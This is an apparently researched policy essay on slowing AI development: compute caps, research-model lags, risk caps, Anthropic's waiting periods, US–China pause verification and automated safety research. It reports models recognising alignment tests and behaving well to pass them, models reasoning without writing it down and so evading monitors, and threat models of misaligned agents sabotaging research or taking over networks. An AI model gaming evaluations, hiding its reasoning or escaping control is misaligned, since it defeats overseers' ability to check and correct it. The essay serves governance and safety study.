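Here K is the company's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold along the way because better models do better research. At full speed, with half the chips on research, the whole climb takes 18 months. Putting other rules into the same equation gives these times, in months:

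| Rule | First half | Pause | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all computing power | 15.1 | none | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| 10% of all computing power | 24.5 | none | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Full speed with a year's pause halfway | 15.1 | 12 | 1.5 | 28.6 |
| A fixed amount, 10% of the starting total | 53.8 | none | 17.0 | 70.8 |

The second row shows the effect of the proposed minimum shares, using the AI Futures Project's assumption that published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of the chips would. The shares add nine months to the first half of the climb and less than one month to the second half, which contains three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario. The year's pause adds about as much time overall, but all of it comes when systems are halfway up.

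The last row differs from the second only in what the 10% refers to. A cap at a fixed amount is stricter than a percentage cap, which lets research grow along with the company's chips. Westover suggests something close to the stricter version, limiting spending on computing power for AI research to 10% of total computing spending at the end of 2026. The figures are only illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed most of the rest.

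Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research changes the capability curve only if the extra chips come from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that if the chips would otherwise have served customers, every capability arrives on the same date as before.

### Why a lag on research models acts on the shape

Under the third option, a company could train new models and sell them immediately, but would have to wait nine months before using them for AI research. The AI Futures Project expects progress to be faster than under the compute shares at low capability, and slower at high capability. The lag would also postpone the moment when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, whereas companies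 usually have more advanced models than the public has seen.

The lag adds a fixed delay to the feedback loop, and Ord proved that growth with a fixed delay cannot become infinite in finite time. This argument follows from combining the proposal with Ord's result, but the AI Futures Project does not make it.

The hyperbola from the four-curve comparison shows what changes. Without a lag, its equation is dA/dt = A²/24, with t in months. With a nine-month lag, progress depends on the models of nine months earlier:

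dA/dt = A(t − 9)²/24

Suppose capability was 1 at every date up to month 0. For the first nine months, researchers have only models at level 1, so capability rises in a straight line to 1.375. For the next nine months, they use the models built during the first nine, and capability reaches 1.9. At month 24, when the original equation gives infinite capability, it is 2.5 here, and at month 27 it is about 2.9.

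The table compares the lag with two other rules. One halves the pace of progress at every level of capability, as a cut in computing power might. The other is a freeze, which *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines as a fixed capability level above which companies can't use models for AI research. The freeze here is at level 2, and all times are in months.

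| Doubling | No rule | Half speed | Nine-month lag | Freeze at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 to 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 48 |
| Infinite at | month 24 | month 48 | never | never |

Halving the pace adds twelve months to the first doubling and a month and a half to the fourth. The lag adds five to eight months to each. The freeze has no effect until capability reaches 2, then makes the curve a straight line. In practice, though, a company with more chips could run more copies of the permitted models and bend the line upwards again.

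Growth still accelerates with a lag. With the nine-month lag, capability is 5 at month 36, 31 at month 54 and about 170 at month 63. A society that needs nine months to respond, and whose protections can withstand up to a twofold increase in capability, falls behind at about month 34 instead of month 6. The lag gives that society much more time, but its response still eventually becomes too slow. Making growth exponential would also require limiting the size of each step, as evaluation gates do.

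In Jones's equation, unlike the toy one, existing technology also affects how hard the next idea is to find, and the lag does not delay that effect. As long as β is zero or more, meaning that ideas do not get easier to find, the undelayed effect produces exponential growth at most, so capability still can't become infinite.

The effect of a lag depends on how strong the feedback is. If AI contributes little to AI research, making researchers use older AI slows them only a little. The AI Futures Project counts this as a political advantage, since people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming should expect the rule to do almost nothing, whereas they would expect to bear the full burden of compute shares.

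Elifland and romeo slightly prefer compute caps to lags overall, because a cap slows progress immediately, while a lag slows it mostly later. Politics aside, they would combine the two.

To verify a lag, auditors have to know when a model was created and what the company is using it for. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company file a short digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor and use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The fingerprint establishes the date, but the company could still secretly run the model on chips the auditor doesn't monitor. For this reason, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a lag requires audited accounts of how a company uses its computing power.

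### A speed limit that adapts to risk

The pause, the shares and the lag all use time as a proxy for safety. The AI Futures Project's fourth option would regulate risk directly. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the danger from a company's plans for the coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. The group gives the example of three companies at the frontier, each limited to roughly a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover.

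The group acknowledges that this number is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would have a combined 42% chance of disaster over 18 months, and 60% over 30 months. The monthly limit would have to be lower if pacing made the dangerous period much longer.

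Gan splits the danger in a way that shows how such a cap would control speed. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. If h is the state hazard per month, k the step hazard per unit of capability, v the speed of progress and S the stock of safety knowledge, the danger per month is

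(h + kv)e^(−S)

If the government caps this at c, rearranging gives the fastest permitted speed:

v = (c × e^S − h) / k

Suppose that, before any safety work, having today's system in use would carry a 2% risk per month (the state hazard) and doubling its capability would add a further 4%. If risk is capped at 1% per month and the company has enough safety knowledge to halve both dangers, the state hazard alone reaches the cap, and development has to stop. If further work brings the total reduction to three quarters, the state hazard drops to 0.5% per month and a doubling adds 1%, so the company may double capability every two months. If the state hazard ever exceeds the cap, the company has to take the system out of use as well as stop development.

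A rule like this can also change the shape of growth. If state hazard rises in proportion to capability and safety knowledge grows at a steady rate σ, the cap on state hazard keeps capability below an exponential that doubles every 0.69/σ months. This limit on capability holds however strong the feedback in AI research is. At Gan's illustrative rate for safety research, the doubling time is about eight months. The limit would rise faster if AI sped up safety research too.

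Unlike a fixed lag, a risk cap would reward companies for choosing safer designs, because a safer company could move faster. It could also add time where the danger is greatest. But these advantages depend on accurate risk assessments, and assessors would have to judge the risk of events that have never happened. They would also need to know which uses of AI count as AI research, whether a company would follow its own emergency plans, and what the company would do if a training run produced a more capable system than it expected.

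Slower progress isn't always safer. If most of the danger comes from having a system in use, and nobody learns much in the meantime, extra months at that level of capability only increase exposure to the danger.

### What Anthropic has proposed and done

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, began to support pacing later than the AI Futures Project did. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

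His plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned this into principles for legislation. They include the 60-to-90-day waiting period and thresholds that would block more capable models unless safety and security had improved to match. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The waiting period is a shorter form of the AI Futures Project's lag. In a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod" for the automation loop.

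Anthropic took some steps on its own, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists:

- It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work may use it.
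- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.
- It restricted access to the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

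The two judgements are compatible because delaying a release holds up one step without stopping the feedback loop. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers, but its researchers keep finding better methods during those weeks and can use them in the next training run.

The 14-day wait acts directly on the loop. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and found 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one.

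In these later estimates, the delay is longer than the wait because each generation starts from a weaker position than it otherwise would. In the toy equation, a three-month lag likewise postpones level 8 by nine months. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is still modest because research continues with the best model already available, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the year or two he wants.

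By Ord's reasoning, even a 14-day lag rules out singular growth, which illustrates how little ruling it out achieves by itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If, as he assumes, six more generations of models separate us from the dangerous level, six full 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

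The best defence of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is that it is an experiment. The company will learn how to run one, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could get longer. But a single company can't do much to slow the whole frontier. In Gan's model, three competing companies complete the rise in capability in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only partially. According to Gan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, would not slow them because it provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

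### Will rivals catch up?

The most common objection to pacing in the United States is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. They would have less to copy if the frontier advanced more slowly. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the lasting American advantage is computing power, about nine times as much as China has, which becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. If Chinese developers started to catch up, American companies could speed up again.

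These replies suggest that the downsides of a short slowdown are acceptable, but they don't show the same for a long one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

Because a country can delay by only about a year, it matters where on the curve the delay falls. In the calculation from Gan's equation, a 10% research share and a one-year pause at the halfway point each delay the finish by about ten months. The pause gives researchers a year with powerful systems, while the research share gives them nine extra months with weaker ones.

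There are two good reasons not to save all the delay for later. First, the second half of the climb lasts three months at full speed, and a government might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the agreed level when AI passed the next one. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so there may not be much time to build the institutions beforehand. Second, a company with poor protection against theft may be better off using its spare months before it has built what a rival would most want to steal.

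### Who decides, and could they abuse it?

Westover objects to safety cases on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to judge whether a dangerous model is safe. That objection applies equally to a monthly risk limit. The AI Futures Project's position has shifted. In August, it called a risk cap its best guess at the ideal system, though one that would take time to prepare. By November, Westover was arguing on the group's blog for a six-month lag or limits on computing power until a science of risk assessment exists.

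Those rules need less judgement, but an auditor still has to decide whether a project that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean would count all such projects. This rule is easier to enforce but discourages some useful safety work.

Subjective rules also give governments more room for abuse. An administration that disliked a company could press assessors to rate it as dangerous, and the company would find it hard to prove bias. A compute share sets the same numerical limit for every company. Officials could still take bribes to overlook violations, but the AI Futures Project expects this to be easier to expose because records would show whether a company had exceeded its limit. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions, but the procedure helps only if someone outside the government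 can enforce it.

### What happens when a pause ends?

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports choosing the speed of AI development but calls a pause a blunder if progress later resumes from a worse position. An overhang of computing power, which the AI Futures Project compares to dry tinder, is one thing that could worsen that position.

Total computing power quadruples during a twelve-month pause, which under Gan's equation doubles the speed of research once it resumes. In the table above, the second half of the climb then takes a month and a half instead of three months. The pause therefore delays the end of the climb by 10.6 months instead of 12, and makes the curve steeper at the most dangerous stage.

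Capability growth can steepen without jumping as long as companies still build the intermediate systems. It could jump if a company skipped those systems and put all its new chips into a single huge training run. Better methods can also accumulate if researchers keep working while training stops. For this reason, Annawang's waiting period lets companies keep training a model before they are allowed to use it, while Anthropic's six-week delay has the opposite design.

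Requiring companies to serve customers during a pause keeps the chips busy but does not remove the overhang, because companies can switch the chips back to research in a day. Limits that apply after the pause work better. If research resumed with only as much computing power as it had before the pause, the second half of the climb would take just over three months, slightly longer than with no pause. A lag on research models would also keep slowing the loop after the pause.

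The AI Futures Project considers the overhang a smaller problem for a domestic pause, because competition from China would keep it short. An international pause might last for years and leave far more computing power available when it ended. For that case, the group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries could destroy each other's chips if the agreement collapsed.

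## How long can rival countries keep an agreed pause?

If American companies paused alone, China might catch up within about a year. Two rivals that paused together could stay paused longer if each could detect the other's cheating in time to respond.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

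### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and that nobody has hidden enough chips to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scheme in which auditors would follow new chips from the few factories that can make them, and investigators would trace existing ones through sales records. Nearly all the chips would then go into licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. The monitoring equipment needs another year or two of development. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre.

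Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that ordinary customer use would stay private and run in data centres whose chips are connected too slowly for efficient training. Research and training would happen in other data centres, whose work would all be published.

The group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hidden project using the other 1.5% would work at roughly a seventh of full speed. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate is shaky because a hidden project could use all the published research. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

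### Why the response window shrinks

The declared chips could be a bigger danger if a country found a way to use them secretly. Gan studies a leader and a follower that have both stopped. If the follower secretly resumes, its capability F_B rises towards the leader's frozen capability F:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, about 11% in Gan's example, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. The follower must close the rest of the gap with its own slower research. That is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

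The response window is the time the leader has to discover the breakout and restart before the follower draws level. It shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Capability is frozen, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which doubles the potential pace of research every year. A breakout that starts later therefore closes the same gap sooner:

| Breakout starts at month | Months until the follower catches up |
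|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

### How much monitoring would countries pay for?

Gan then works out when keeping the agreement is better for each country than cheating. In his example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time. Monitoring detects a breakout at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of missing it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

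3.2e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for m above 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months. It falls below that at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

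All these numbers are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The comparisons between cases are more useful than the dates:

| Case | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
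| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. In the half-cost case, the agreement doesn't necessarily fail at month 31.8, because so little of the planned 36-month pause remains by then that the leader would restart before a cheating rival could catch up.

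Since monitoring costs make so much difference, research on verification could be very valuable before negotiations start. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, argues that near-term research could reduce both the costs and the security concerns.

Gan's test is also a weak standard of security. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout still has a 68% chance of succeeding. A rival would hold back only because the consequences of being caught would be so severe. Catching nine breakouts in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for even at the start.

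### The shape of computing power

Gan's result depends on an input that keeps growing while capability stands still. To see how much the shape of that growth matters, suppose the rivals are equal and a breakout becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as 12 months of full-speed research would have made at the start of the pause. The exponential row below uses Gan's formula, and the other rows extend his reasoning to different curves for research capacity, which is the pace of research that the available computing power allows.

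| Research capacity during the pause | Window at month 12 | Window at month 24 | Falls below 6.89 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 | 12 | never |
| Doubles in a year, then stops at 2.45 times | 7.4 | 7.1 | never |
| Grows in a straight line, doubling in a year | 7.7 | 5.6 | month 16 |
| Doubles every year | 7.0 | 3.9 | month 12 |
| Hyperbola, 24/(24 − t) | 6.0 | 0 | month 10 |

A cap on computing power stops the window from shrinking, and it needn't take effect on the first day. In the second row, computing power grows sixfold over about 15 months before it levels off, and the window settles just above the minimum. On the exponential, the window eventually halves every year, so any fixed response time becomes too long. On the hyperbola, the window is always half the time left until the curve becomes infinite.

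Slower exponential growth also lets a pause last longer. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites the AI Futures Project's figures, in which computing power grows by only 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, doubling every one to three years instead of every six months. At those rates, Gan's formula for equal rivals gives a last supportable month between 22 and 60, instead of 12. The pause would last the planned five years only at the slowest rate.

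Hidden software progress would shrink a rival's response window faster, even under a cap on chips. If a country secretly found methods that doubled the pace of its research, its rival would have only as much time to respond 12 months into the pause as it would otherwise have had after 24. Plan A could also create a public stock of such methods, because companies would publish new algorithms and the countries would ban the dangerous ones. A country that cheated could start using all the banned algorithms at once, so the pace of its research would jump.

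### Where on the curve the pause falls

Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, but Plan A's begins much later, when AI matches top human experts in every field. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's default trajectory, in which superintelligence is two months away at that point. If a breakout is decisive once it reaches superintelligence, the window is two months and Gan's condition fails from the start.

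The window might be even shorter. Forethought calculates that computing power would have grown about a hundredfold by 2033. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that this would make research about ten times as fast, which would shorten the two-month window to six days. At Gan's prices, deterring such a breakout would take more than 30 times as much monitoring as the countries would buy. Plan A would therefore need continuous monitoring inside the data centres and a response within days.

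### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan's example assumes a race has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe. If the leader instead believes the 80% estimate from his simulation, it would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. If the risk is only 28%, avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once. The agreement therefore depends on a fairly narrow range of beliefs about the danger.

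In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks the pause at the start and overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to top-expert AI, because the leader is much faster once it restarts. Cheating is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. But the leader's computing power grows too, which shortens the time it needs to break out. If a decisive breakout takes the equivalent of 12 months' progress, letting the follower's window shrink accordingly moves the last month in which the pause can be supported from 18.9 to 12.4.

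In Gan's model, the more alike the rivals are, the less time an agreed pause can last. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and Gan finds that cooperation is then never supportable at the baseline cost. Plan A would deliberately make the countries more alike by publishing research and raising China's computing power from a tenth of America's to more than half. That gives China a reason to sign, but in Gan's model it also shortens how long the agreement can last.

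Gan considers two countries, but Forethought expects that during the 2030s more countries and companies will acquire enough chips and software for a fast breakout. Everyone else would have to watch each of them for cheating.

### Would anyone destroy the chips?

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction if the window is only days long. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within the United States' reach. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other country to keep running.

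Forethought doubts that a government would destroy its rival's chips if the deal collapsed. If the United States cheated, it could copy its best models elsewhere before China acted. China would then have to choose between joining a race and destroying the data centres on both sides. Destroying them would damage China's own economy and leave each country with the older chips it had in storage, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. Hesitating would also be dangerous, because by 2040 computing power would be about 10,000 times its 2030 level. An intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year might then take less than a day by Forethought's calculation, or about four days by Kokotajlo's rule.

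Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, at least initially, which is to ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. This would remove the growth behind Gan's clock. But software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do, and making models larger may be safer than switching to new designs whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought's best argument for starting this way is that governments could later allow more chips, but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy chips already earning money. The AI Futures Project also sees advantages in limiting computing power, including easier enforcement.

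### What arms control suggests

Rivals have kept verified agreements for much longer than 19 months. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the two countries fell out over Ukraine. But the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Politics ended these agreements, so even a technically perfect arrangement might not last.

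The START treaties are good evidence that enemies will accept inspections, but weaker evidence about a pause in AI. Both sides kept enough warheads to retaliate, so neither could have disarmed the other with a small secret build-up. The Iran deal is a closer comparison because negotiators designed it to leave time to respond, by keeping Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

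AI inspections could also reveal more than whether a country is cheating. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so he leaves out this risk. Plan A would make countries publish their research anyway, which they may find harder to accept than having their missiles counted.

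A 1989 US government assessment of START distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. In an AI pause, the time available for all three would keep shrinking. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to detect a breakout within a year, and they find one after ten months. If the breakout began on the first day of Gan's pause, the leader would still be ahead when inspectors found it. If it began at month 12, the follower would have overtaken the leader about six weeks earlier. Gan suggests either a treaty deadline for detection that gets shorter over time or an earlier scheduled restart.

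## Can safety research grow as fast as capability?

Rivals that agree to pause gain time, but the time only helps if someone uses it to make AI safer. Human safety researchers are scarce, so AI companies want AI to do much of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that as AI begins to build itself, safety research increasingly needs automation to keep pace. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capability research, safety research could keep up even if capability grows hyperbolically.

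### Two rates of research

Let A be capability, as before, and let S be the amount of safety research completed so far. Suppose both kinds of research depend on how good AI is:

dA/dt = kA^p

dS/dt = cA^q

The exponent p is the r of the earlier growth equation, and q measures how strongly better AI speeds up safety research. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dS/dA = (c/k)A^(q−p)

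This is the amount of safety research completed for each unit of capability gained. If q equals p, it is always c/k. The speed and shape of growth would then stop mattering, because capability would reach any given level with the same amount of safety research completed, whether it doubled in a year or a week and whether it grew exponentially or hyperbolically. The ratio c/k would still matter, because if it was too low at the start, it would stay too low.

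If q is 0, safety research proceeds at a constant rate, perhaps because people do it or because its experiments take a fixed time. The table shows how much safety research gets done during each doubling of capability in this case and in some less pessimistic ones. Both capability curves, an exponential and a hyperbola, start at 1 and reach 2 after twelve months. Research is measured in months of work at the starting pace.

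| Curve | Pace of safety research | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Total ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant (q = 0) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | no limit |
| Hyperbola | Constant (q = 0) | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Hyperbola | Doubles when capability quadruples (q = ½) | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 48 |
| Hyperbola | Doubles when capability doubles (q = 1) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | no limit |
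| Hyperbola | Rises as fast as capability research (q = 2) | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | no limit |

Safety research can therefore speed up without limit and still not finish in time. In the third row, its pace keeps rising, but only 48 months' worth of research gets done before the curve becomes infinite. The total is unlimited only if q is at least p − 1.

Whether q = p − 1 is enough depends on how quickly the need for safety research grows. It is enough if each doubling of capability requires a fixed amount of new safety research, but q has to match p if each extra unit of capability does.

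A single slow component can keep q low. Suppose a tenth of the work on every safety project is human judgement that AI cannot speed up. Safety research can then never go more than ten times as fast as at the start, so fewer than 240 months' worth can be done under hyperbolic growth. Similar bottlenecks could also slow capability research, in which case its growth would no longer be hyperbolic. Automating safety research fails as a strategy only if bottlenecks slow safety research more than capability research.

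### What AI can already do

AI has done well at safety research that a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying requests designed to get around safety training. Each agent took one failure, searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to improve the method.

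The best methods greatly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each on the same problems, and the researchers' methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

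The experiment compared people who had one working day with the best of the agents' attempts. It also involved only one generation of AI, so we cannot estimate q from it. Measuring q would require repeating the experiment on several generations, with a matching experiment for capability research.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests for them already existed. No such tests exist for other safety problems, such as how to supervise AI on work that people cannot judge or how to get a model to reveal what it knows. METR's finding that models had designed no useful new tests of AI suggests that automation is much further behind on these problems.

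Some capability research is also hard to score, and OpenAI's agents did far better at some capability research tasks than at others. But a failed capability idea usually results in a weaker model, whereas a failed safety idea can look like a success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. An automated researcher that relied on the original score would have concluded that the problem was solved.

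### Looking inside the models

The researchers who corrected that score work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If they could fully explain a model's workings, they would depend much less on tests of its behaviour. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult. The team now favours work that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

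Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has been easier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so.

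The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true or readable descriptions, so researchers have to confirm the findings in other ways. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitoring them, as Pachocki warned. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two-rate model leaves this out because S can only rise in it. If each gain in capability also makes some existing safety knowledge obsolete, part of the new research only replaces what has stopped working.

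Better models can also make safety research more productive because researchers can learn more from studying them. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, but he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Models that cheat and deceive give researchers something to study, which is a reason to think q has been above zero since 2023. It is less clear that a model ten times as capable would be ten times as informative, especially if it wrote down less of its reasoning.

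### Learn first, then develop

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how productive safety research must be for a government to keep two promises. The first is a ceiling on the risk, in any month, of irreversibly losing human control over AI, much like the AI Futures Project's risk cap. The second is a deadline: each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

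This section uses the model from Gan's work on pacing, in which the climb in capability takes 18 months at full speed. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces both state hazard and step hazard, for the current system and every later one. Companies use 5% of their computing power for safety research, and each month of that research removes 8.3% of all later danger. In Gan's main case, this percentage doesn't rise as AI improves (q = 0).

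Growth at full speed therefore leaves little time for safety research in the second half of the climb, when three quarters of the total danger occurs. The first half lasts 15.1 months, and research during that time cuts the danger of any given system by 73%. The second half lasts 2.9 months, and research removes only 22% of the danger that is left.

Under Gan's alternative, companies put all their computing power into safety research for a year while capability stands still. They then follow the original full-speed path exactly one year late. Computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability work that would have taken half of the chips now takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing until capability growth ends at month 30.

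In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. Both numbers depend on judgements, and they assume different things about safety research:

- The 75% is the AI Futures Project's own estimate for a full-speed takeoff, and Gan scales the hazards to match it.
- The 8.3% a month comes from the same group's estimate that government limits on risk would cut the probability to about 40%. Gan treats those limits as a one-year pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, and solves for the rate that would produce such a fall.
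- The 8% assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as that. This is the lowest productivity at which learning first for a year keeps the danger below the ceiling. At the productivity behind the 75% figure, the policy leaves a 2% risk.

Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Using a lower estimate doesn't change how productive safety research has to be, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

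Without any safety research, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it 5.8 times. With every chip on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or 17.2 months in total. The climb and the permitted delay together last 30 months. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value, no policy can keep the hazard under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy can.

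In this model, raising safety research's share of chips from 5% to 100% makes the research only 2.7 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated chips and the other half grows with the square root of that share.

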